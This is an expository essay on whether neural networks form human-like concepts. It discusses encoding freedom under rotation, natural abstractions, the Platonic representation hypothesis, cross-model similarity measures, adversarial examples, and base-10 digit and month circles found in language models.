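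### Small weights and simple functions

Weight decay, a common addition to training, steadily shrinks the weights, much as a penalty in the loss on the sum of their squares would. In the spring example, the obvious encoding needs weights of 1, 0, 0 and 1 to store the state and −2 and 0 to read the force, and the squares of these weights add up to 6. The encoding that gives (7, 4) needs 2, 1, 1 and 1 to store the state and −2 and 2 to read the force, and the squares add up to 15. Weight decay therefore favours the obvious encoding over the one that gives (7, 4).

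Weight decay doesn't penalise a rotation. The matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns (3, 1) into (2.6, −1.8). The next layer computes the force with weights (−1.2, 1.6), which again gives −6, and the squared weights across both layers again sum to 6. So weight decay removes lopsided mixtures but leaves rotated ones, in which no single neuron represents the position.

Weight decay can favour a particular unit of measurement. Suppose a network stores the position with weight c and computes the force from the stored value with weight −2/c. The penalty, c² + 4/c², is smallest when c is the square root of 2, so the network stores a position of 3 metres as about 4.24. The favoured unit depends on the sizes of the weights on either side, and would match the metre only by coincidence.

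Researchers often say that training also favours simple functions. Such a bias can't favour (3, 1) over (7, 4), because both networks compute the same function. It can affect content and method, for example by favouring a short rule for the force over a list of memorised cases, and it may help to explain why separately trained networks come to represent similar things. Its strength depends partly on the optimizer. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a small transformer trained with Muon failed on related data that it hadn't been trained on, while one trained with gradient descent handled it. The paper connects this with the order in which the networks learn features, which is one after another with gradient descent but together with Muon. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect a general account of such effects but acknowledge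 that no unified one exists yet.

### Noise and sparsity

Engineers often add randomness during training, for instance through dropout, which sets some neurons to zero at random. A network that stores the position in a single neuron loses it whenever dropout zeroes that neuron, but if a hundred neurons share the position, losing a few does little harm. Dropout therefore favours encodings in which many neurons share each quantity, rather than the tidy layout a person would choose.

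Rounding has a similar effect. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted to store each number in a language model with 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values. If one neuron's value is 20 times larger than the rest, 16 evenly spaced values covering the whole range are too far apart to distinguish the smaller numbers. Rotating the activations spreads the large value over all the neurons. With rotation and 4-bit storage, the largest Llama-2 model kept 99 per cent of its performance on a set of standard tasks. This shows that an encoding can tolerate errors better when every neuron holds a mixture of the original neurons' values. It doesn't show what training produces, because the rotation came after training.

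A penalty on active neurons, by contrast, would favour keeping two quantities apart if usually only one is present. Under the obvious encoding, (3, 0) uses one neuron, but the mixed encoding turns it into (6, 3), which uses two. Of these mechanisms, sparsity probably gives the best reason to expect human-like features, since many of our words also name things that are absent most of the time, such as dogs and wheels. Sparse autoencoders rely on the same idea, though separately trained ones don't always find the same features. But the idea helps little with physics, because a moving ball's position and velocity are both nearly always nonzero.

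### Does readability between layers imply readability to people?

Later layers have to use the output of earlier layers, and some optimists think this makes networks easier for people to understand. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* argues that we can probably build systems that perform well and are much more interpretable than current ones. It calls a system interpretable, roughly, if people can understand its algorithms in the abstract and change its internal states with predictable results.

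Every part of a network keeps changing during training. Optimists argue that if one circuit used a private, fragile code, each change to that circuit would disrupt the circuits that depend on it. Circuits can develop together more quickly if they share a code that is robust and easy to use. Optimists conclude that networks that train easily should have representations that many of their parts can read, and that people should find these easier to read too. They also point out that transformers reuse the encoding of an input word when a later layer makes the same word more likely as output, which a network using the shortest possible code would not need to do.

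The first half of the argument is plausible. Huang (2026), in *Muon as a Residual Connection*, suggests that Muon works well because it helps to keep each layer's output usable by later layers. The inference that people can therefore interpret that output is much weaker. Elhage and colleagues trained a transformer with a different fixed random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, so each layer worked in axes unrelated to those of any other. The model learned essentially as well as an ordinary one. A layer reads by taking weighted sums, and the weights can adjust to any rotation, but a person who inspects one neuron at a time can't make that adjustment.

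Still, a linear probe also takes weighted sums, so it can probably read any quantity that many layers can read, provided that somebody thinks to look for it. The argument from readability therefore gives some reason to expect translatable encodings, but hardly any reason to expect familiar ones.

The best evidence for the optimists comes from Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text, averaged over a thousand texts. This gave them a direction for each word. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the directions for "halfway" and "done" were active, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the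 answer. These directions also connected more broadly with the model's weights than other directions did, both where circuits write and where they read. So the representations that circuits share most widely seem to be ones that people can put into words.

But most of the model's features lay outside this shared set. When this set was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and drew many inferences, and struggled mainly with more complex reasoning. The method produced mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also starts from the vocabulary, so it could not have found a widely shared representation that no word describes.

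A simpler explanation for why the shared format is tied to words is that a language model has to produce them. Its last layer turns activations into a score for each item in the vocabulary, so directions linked to words are useful to any circuit that affects the output. If a network that predicts the path of a ball develops a shared format across its layers for the same reason, we should expect that format to be tied to the measurements the network has to predict. These may not be the quantities a physicist would use to explain the motion.

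## Why expect networks to share human concepts, and do they?

Training leaves largely undetermined how a network encodes information, but networks and people might still encode the same information because they learn about the same world. Researchers have developed this idea into several hypotheses, which differ in how much agreement they predict and why.

### Universality

Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks do different tasks, which they call universality. They found curve detectors in four image classifiers (InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and all four also had neurons that detect sharp objects against blurred backgrounds. A couple of these low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers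 could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it to interpret different vision models.

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for shared features anecdotal. Neurons in two networks can respond to nearly the same photographs without representing the same thing. For example, a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies will usually be active together. To demonstrate shared features properly, researchers would need to find matching features in several layers of several networks and then show that similar weights connect them.

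Curve detectors are also a favourable case for finding shared features. Edges and curves are an efficient way to describe almost any photograph, so networks could share them and still differ in how they represent anything more complicated. A search for matches will also tend to find familiar features, because people recognise a curve detector immediately but are unlikely to look for a second network's version of a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

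### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has tried to explain why such agreement should go beyond edges. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, has three parts: most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary much smaller than a full description, these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and many kinds of mind, including neural networks, will learn roughly the same ones.

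Wentworth gives the example of a gear, which is made of an enormous number of jiggling atoms. To predict what the rest of the gearbox does, we need only one summary of those atoms, the angle through which the gear has turned. He argues that chaos often produces such summaries. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until we can no longer predict where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed, so only these remain useful for prediction.

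*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes part of the hypothesis mathematically precise. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as a coin's bias. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads, and we flip it 1,000 times and split the results into two halves, X₁ and X₂.

A latent mediates between the halves if, once we know the latent, neither half gives us any further information about the other. For the bias, this means that

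P(X₁, X₂ | p) = P(X₁ | p) × P(X₂ | p).

If we don't know p, seeing 450 heads in the first half makes us expect about 450 in the second. If we already know that p is 0.9, we expect about 450 in the second half whatever happened in the first.

A latent is redundant if we can work it out from either half alone. The bias is approximately redundant. If p is 0.6, the share of heads in 500 flips will usually be within about four percentage points of 60 per cent, so both halves give much the same answer. A natural latent is one that both mediates and is redundant.

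Many quantities meet only one of the conditions. The complete record of the first half mediates, because it leaves nothing about the first half to learn. But it isn't redundant, because we can't tell from the second half what order the earlier heads and tails came in. The side the coin favours is close to redundant, because we can nearly always tell it from either half. Wentworth and Lorell considered two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. One batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. But the favoured side doesn't mediate. If we know only that the coin favours heads, the first half still helps us predict whether the second will contain 300 heads or 450.

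Wentworth and Lorell proved that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. A redundant latent can be worked out from either half alone, so it contains only information that the halves share, and a mediator has to account for everything they share. If Alice explains the flips with a natural latent and Bob explains them with some other mediator, then her latent is a function of his, and his model can be translated into hers. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob's latent might be the complete record of either half, and hers would have to be something that can be worked out from whichever he used.

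This theorem is about what can be translated and doesn't show that a network will use a natural latent, but Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that many will. The first 500 coin flips have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible records but only 501 possible counts of heads, and the count is as good as the record for predicting the remaining flips. A network with a narrow layer between its input and its prediction would benefit from keeping the count, or something equivalent. A network that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs would also benefit from tracking quantities it can recover from many different parts of the data.

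### What the theorem leaves open

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, but the two need not be the same number. Alice might use the bias p and Bob the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A bias of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a bias of 0.9 about 2.2, and a bias of 0.99 about 4.6. Knowing the log-odds is the same as knowing the bias, so Bob's latent also mediates and is redundant, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either latent.

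Unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit, bias and log-odds can't be converted into each other with a multiplier and a constant. Raising the bias from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0.9 to 0.99. A linear probe for the bias would therefore give distorted readings on a network that stored the log-odds. A researcher might conclude that the network represented the bias poorly, even though the log-odds contain the same information.

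The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. The remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 determine the number 375, but recovering it from them takes some arithmetic. If a network used a similarly awkward encoding, a human concept could be a function of its activations and still be hard to find.

The theorem also makes assumptions that may not hold for real networks. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions, divide the world into the same parts and use latents that account for everything those parts have in common. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires some quantity on which the parts agree with certainty, so most interesting cases are approximate. A looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent is easier to find in practice but gives weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that the stricter kind exists wherever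 the looser kind does, but an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the bolder claim that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either gradually recover a model of the reality behind them.

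Huh and colleagues expect larger and more general networks to have more similar representations. A representation that has to serve many tasks must satisfy many constraints, which leaves fewer candidates. A larger network is also more likely to be able to find the best candidate, and training favors simple functions, which should steer it away from needlessly complicated ones. These reasons are much weaker for a network that only predicts the paths of balls. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that special-purpose systems might not converge, because a shortcut detached from reality may work better for a narrow task.

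They worked out one idealised case mathematically. Imagine a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data, it gives observations a and b activations f(a) and f(b) such that

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

The left side is the inner product, which we get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The fraction on the right is how often a and b occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. For example, if lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the inner product of their lists is log 8 plus the constant.

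Suppose one network is trained on pictures of events and another on sentences about them, and every event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do, so both networks arrive at the same inner products.

The networks could still have different activations, because a rotation leaves inner products unchanged. The rotation in the previous section, for example, turns (3, 1) and (1, 2) into (2.6, −1.8) and (2.2, 0.4), and the inner product is 5 before and after. So even in this ideal world, networks would represent the same relations between things, but not necessarily along the same axes.

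Real pictures and sentences carry partly different information. Huh and colleagues doubt that any sentence could convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and they ask how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". To test how much this matters, they used a language model to shorten detailed captions. The more detail a caption kept, the better the language models' representations matched those of vision models.

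### Is the agreement in the world or in the learners?

Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that different learners often form the same concepts, and compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because both need to move efficiently through water. But that shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid are aquatic predators too, but they have no backbone and evolved a very different form. Kulveit thinks shared concepts likewise depend on shared circumstances, such as similar data, senses, scale and architecture. If so, agreement between today's networks may be real and useful but disappear when engineers change how they build or train them.

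Some of these circumstances are nearly universal. Computation always uses energy, so any learner benefits from short descriptions. An exact description of an apple would need something like 10²⁵ numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are usually enough. Kulveit therefore expects even aliens to have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of objects. He expects categories like "liquid" and "container" from aliens who live at about our scale, and "apple" and "promise" only from those who study the Earth or learn from human data.

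One reply to Kulveit is that nearly all learners face the pressures Wentworth's hypothesis relies on: to predict well and to save time and memory. On this view, learners with different senses should still share many concepts, even if each has a few of its own. Current networks are a poor test between the two positions because they have so much else in common. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so vision and language models both learn from records of what people notice. Agreement between these models is good evidence that the next model trained on human data will share their concepts, but weaker evidence that a network trained on, say, simulations of colliding galaxies would.

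Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Every sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium has the same temperature, and once we know it, the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent. Sceptics point out that even here physicists make choices that the microscopic laws don't dictate. For instance, they define the entropy of a gas by dividing its possible states into cells and counting the cells, and in classical physics the size of a cell is arbitrary. That choice seems harmless, because for a fixed amount of gas, changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy and leaves the temperature unchanged. The choice of which quantities to track is more serious, because an observer who could follow individual molecules would have much less use for temperature.

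Several comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raise a related doubt, that a summary can be useful without being the only useful one. One describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this third island for a refuge in case of trouble, although it need not exist. The navigators had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above. So two groups with the same kind of brain used different concepts for the same task. But the anthropologists eventually worked out what the navigators meant, so the example is better evidence for expecting translatable concepts than for expecting alien ones.

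Wentworth replied that not every mind will use every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, for example. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. He argues that this is why we can learn what a word means from a few examples. His reply is plausible for snow, but if he is right, we can't predict that a network will have any particular human concept. Networks could also find natural abstractions that people have missed. Another commenter notes that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and we may lack something equally useful.

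Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, is often cited as expecting far less agreement. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to use concepts alien to ours, at least "in the places which matter". In an extreme version of this view, a system would predict everything with quantum field theory and have no concept of a tree. This is unlikely because no machine could track every particle in a forest. A system that predicts forests needs shorter descriptions, though these might not match human concepts.

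Yudkowsky's reply, posted under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, was more moderate. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, because the concept of an electron helps predict the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what they make possible, and the least in concepts that involve the system itself. For example, a person's idea of what is "easy to understand" depends on how human effort works, and an AI system may have no counterpart to it. Yudkowsky and Wentworth therefore disagree less about whether AI systems would share human concepts of physics than their reputations suggest.

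### Measuring agreement between networks

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs, or matching ones such as a picture and its caption. They can't compare the resulting activations number by number, because the networks may have layers of different sizes and unrelated axes. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each input i, they found the k inputs whose activations were most similar to its own in one network, Nₖ(i), and did the same in the other network to get N′ₖ(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

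S = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k,

where n is the number of inputs. A score of 1 means that the networks agree on every neighbour.

Rotating all of a network's activations together, reversing a sign or changing the unit doesn't change which ones are close to each other, so the score doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But other changes of encoding can affect it, even if a later layer could undo them. In the spring example from the previous section, the state (0, 0) is at a distance of 1 from (1, 0) and about 1.4 from (1, −1). The mixed encoding leaves (0, 0) in place but moves the other two states to (2, 1) and (1, 0), at distances of about 2.2 and 1. The nearest neighbour of (0, 0) has changed, although a linear probe could read position and velocity from either network. A low score can therefore underestimate how much content two networks share. Nor can we tell from a high score which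 features make two inputs neighbours.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly than those that performed badly. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its nearest neighbours for a caption matched the vision models' nearest neighbours for the corresponding image. This is striking because many of the vision models were trained without sentences, and the language models without images.

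However, the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average about 1.6 of an image's ten neighbours matched. With 1,024 images, chance would produce about 0.1 matches. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that size alone can make networks look more alike. Many researchers use a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. When each input has a long list of activations and there are few inputs, CKA gives a positive score even to random numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 10 layers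 each have only 100, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and took the score that only 5 per cent of the results exceeded as the threshold, τ. The calibrated score is

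(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below the threshold. If s is 0.4 and τ is 0.3, for example, the calibrated score is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. It had a similar effect on other measures that compare the overall arrangement of inputs, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them. They describe this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, which seems fair, although the shared "model of reality" is now much looser.

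*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The shared-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts how many links two models' trees have in common. After the same calibration, all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

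They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the two models. The mildest version reduced the credit to about 0.91 for a 10 per cent difference, and the scores kept 83 to 86 per cent of their original value. A version ten times stricter reduced the credit to 0.39 for the same difference, and the scores kept 35 to 39 per cent. A stricter rule would lower the scores anyway, but the tendency for agreement to increase with model size also weakened. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on exact distances.

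Their evidence about distances is convincing, but the evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two models that agreed only on nearest neighbours would therefore share many links. This may also help explain why the new measure and the old one ranked the 204 pairs almost identically (correlation 0.97).

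For physics, the most relevant comparison is *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which examined nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take in chemical formulas written as text, and others take in the positions of atoms in space. On structures like those in their training data, the better models had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations differed from one another. On very different structures, nearly all the models had representations that contained little information. So networks can develop similar representations of matter without learning from human descriptions of everyday life, but so far only within the range of their training data. People still chose which substances to include and which properties to calculate, and the similarity between the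 models' representations doesn't show that they use a chemist's concepts.

### Comparing networks with people

Two networks could have similar representations that still differ from ours, so researchers also compare networks with people directly. The results for colour are encouraging. People judge orange to be closer to red than to blue, and Huh and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours in much the same way. They got a similar arrangement by counting how often colours appear near each other in photographs.

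Results for objects are more mixed. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) asked people to pick the odd one out of three objects and compared their choices with those predicted from the activations of vision models. Model size and architecture had little effect on how well the two matched, while the training data and training task mattered much more. This fits Kulveit's view better than the idea that scale by itself leads to human concepts. But fitting a linear transformation to the activations using one set of human judgements substantially improved agreement with other sets, so the models evidently contained much of the relevant information but weighted it differently from people.

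*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) examined the properties behind such choices. People relied mostly on what an object is, such as an animal or a tool, while the network in the study relied more on visual properties. Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name, but on closer comparison they differed substantially from the human ones. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a network has the concept the label suggests.

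Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, show how much a network's concepts can differ from human ones. A classifier that normally recognises apples may confidently label a photograph of an apple as a toaster after changes that a person would barely notice. One possible explanation is that the network has made a mistake and the pattern it responds to is meaningless.

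*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks can classify images using predictive patterns that people don't notice. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog, for example, until a classifier labelled it a cat, and then gave it the label "cat". They did this throughout a training set, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a human. Yet a new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary, unaltered photographs far better than chance. It could only have learned this from the faint patterns that the alterations had added, so these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and help to predict the label there.

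These features pass all three tests for a representation, since an experimenter can even make them misrepresent a dog as a cat. They are among the best candidates for alien concepts, but people may still be able to understand patterns they can't see, just as physicists understand ultraviolet light.

Changing how a network takes in images may make its concepts more like ours. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit describes how Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several versions of each image at once, from sharp to very coarse, and required consistent answers across them. Attacks on these classifiers changed images in ways that made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes. Kulveit concludes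 that networks will converge on our visual concepts if their architecture treats large and small scales alike.

That conclusion may be too generous. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) designed attacks specifically for these classifiers. Accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell to 11 per cent, compared with 62 per cent under the earlier attacks. The earlier attacks had produced sensible-looking changes partly because the classifiers' design hid their weak points. So a network's concept of an apple can match ours on every ordinary photograph, and even under some attacks, but differ from ours on inputs that nobody has tried.

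## Does human notation turn up inside networks trained on human text?

Numbers are the clearest test, because nothing about the number 375 favours writing it in base 10. But language models learn from text in which nearly every number appears in decimal digits. If human conventions appear in activations anywhere, they should appear in the activations that represent numbers.

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model takes as input. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes how model families split numbers differently. Google's PaLM, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's early Llama models treat every digit as a separate token. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. For these models, 375 is a single vocabulary item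 that doesn't show that its middle digit is 7, so the model can learn this only from how people use the number.

### Reading digits off a circle

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the mistakes models make in addition. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. If a model added magnitudes with a little noise, we would expect near misses such as 831 or 834. But models are more likely to answer 633 or 823, which are further away and have one wrong digit. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100.

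They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. If it compared magnitudes, it should make many more errors on 121 and 122 than on 121 and 221. It was wrong 6 per cent of the time when the units differed, 3 per cent when the tens differed and 8 per cent when the hundreds differed.

These errors suggested that the model represents digits separately, so Levy and Geva trained a probe for each digit. Their probes look for digits arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock. In base b, the digit d belongs at the point

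(cos(360° × d/b), sin(360° × d/b)).

In base 10, each digit is 36° further around the circle than the one before. The digit 7 is therefore at 252°, the point (−0.31, −0.95), and 9 is next to 0. The probe computes two weighted sums of the activation, uses them as the coordinates of a point, and converts the point's angle into a digit.

Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was no more than about 20 per cent. Base 5 did better than most, which makes sense because a number's last digit in base 5 depends only on its last decimal digit. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

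The result is more striking for Llama than for Mistral, because Mistral receives numbers one digit at a time. Llama's probes, which Levy and Geva had trained only on numerals, also decoded the words from "zero" to "fifty" correctly up to 69 per cent of the time, so the encoding isn't tied to the written digits.

The researchers edited these circles to test whether Llama uses them. Moving a point halfway round the circle adds 5 to the digit, so the 7 in 375 becomes a 2 and the number becomes 325. They made this change in an early layer as the model processed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". The answer was exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and close to it in about half. A comparable edit that treated the number as a magnitude along a line succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

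This is good evidence that the circles affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses nothing else. Levy and Geva had to multiply the edit by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that the model may represent the number in several ways, and that a stronger edit would make it rely more on this one.

The experiments also don't show that the model stores a separate tens digit. Suppose it places the whole number on a circle that repeats every 100, with 3.6° between consecutive numbers. The numbers 30 to 39 then lie between 108° and 140.4°. A probe can turn the circle back by 16.2°, which brings them all within 18° of 108°, the correct position for the digit 3. The same turn works for the other nine digits. Moving a point halfway round this circle adds or subtracts 50, which again changes the tens digit by 5. Circles that repeat every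 10, 100 and 1,000 could therefore pass both tests even if the model stored no separate digits, although their periods would still come from base 10.

### Where the period of ten comes from

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such periods in embeddings, the activations that a model's input table assigns to each token before the first layer. Suppose we plot the value at one position in the embedding for each number from 0 to 999. Fourier analysis breaks this curve into waves and measures how strong each one is. A strong wave with period 10 means the values tend to repeat every ten numbers.

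They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they tested, including several that weren't transformers. The models ranged from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The same peaks appeared in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words around it. The peaks even appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no learning. This is probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

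The raw counts show why we should be careful with such peaks. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They then used linear probes to find each number's remainder on division by 2, 5, 10 and other divisors, scoring the probes on a scale where 0 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect. For a transformer, the probes scored 96 for whether a number was even and 85 for its last digit. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a memory with each token, had an even stronger peak at period 10, but its probes scored about 0.

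One of their constructed examples explains how this can happen. Place each number n on a line at

e(n) = 5 × (the last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

If B is 0.03, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can easily separate them. If B is 31, 7 lies at 35, 17 at 66 and 997 at 3,104, with numbers of every other ending in between, so a linear probe can do hardly any better than guess.

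The peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases because it depends on the average position of the numbers with each last digit, and these averages are always 5 apart. If the averages were all the same, there would be no peak and a linear probe would have nothing to separate. The peak is therefore necessary for a linear probe to work, but it isn't sufficient, because numbers with the same last digit may be too scattered to separate from the rest, as they were in the LSTM.

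To find out what makes the last digit readable, Fu and colleagues altered the transformer's training text. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the peaks remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29 when they moved real sequences of numbers into unrelated texts, and from 85 to 72 when they limited the model's context to 64 tokens. Whether the last digit is readable therefore depends on the words and other numbers that people use alongside a number.

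The optimizer and the network's design matter too. Training the transformer with a version of Adam instead of Muon lowered the score for the last digit from 85 to 72. Giving the LSTM residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised its score from about 0 to 39.

Some of what the models represent about numbers doesn't come from base 10. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings also scored 84 for the remainder on division by 7, which has no simple connection with decimal digits. The smaller models scored at or near chance.

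### What the tokenizer contributes

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, using a tokenizer that splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits. To add 12,745 and 3,618, the model has to add 745 and 618, which makes 1,363, then write 363 and carry 1. The last token of the answer is always the sum's remainder on division by 1,000. Remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 are useful because these numbers all divide 1,000. With numbers of up to nine digits, the probes for all three remainders were almost perfect.

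When every number and answer was below 1,000, each was a single token and the model never had to carry. The periods then varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. We should expect this, because base 10 appears nowhere in such data and the tokens could be any 1,000 symbols with an addition table.

The researchers then changed the base. With base 10, the probes could recover remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. With base 15, they could recover those for 3, 5 and 15, and with base 16, none. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because 10 and 15 can be split into smaller factors with no common divisor other than 1 (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), whereas 16 can't. This doesn't fully explain why the base-16 network didn't use whether a number is even, which would have narrowed down the last digit. But the comparison between 10 and 15 shows that the periods follow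 the numeral system in the data.

A tokenizer can also make a convention harder to use. Dutulescu and colleagues cite evidence that models add less accurately when the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. Such a tokenizer splits 12345 into 123 and 45 but leaves 678 whole, so the groups don't line up for addition.

### Months and weekdays

Language models also arrange some words in circles. Engels and colleagues, whom Levy and Geva cite, found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle of months to a symmetry in how people write. How often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are, so January appears with March about as often as June appears with August.

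A simplified case shows why this produces a circle. Imagine a table of how often each pair of months occurs together, with 1 for neighbouring months (including December and January), 1 for each month paired with itself, and 0 for all other pairs. Now give month number i the value cos(30° × i), and use the table to replace each month's value with the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values. Since

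cos(30° × (i − 1)) + cos(30° × i) + cos(30° × (i + 1)) = 2.73 × cos(30° × i),

the wave keeps its shape and only gets larger. The same is true of the sine wave. Methods that compress such a table keep the patterns that it enlarges most. Apart from a constant, these are the cosine and sine waves that take a whole year to repeat. Each month therefore gets two coordinates, cos(30° × i) and sin(30° × i), which place it on a circle.

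Karkada and colleagues proved that the symmetry shapes the geometry of word embeddings, and their predictions also matched large language models. The circle of months survived when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable that affects many words at once. The season could be one such variable, because January and February could end up close together if both often appear with "snow".

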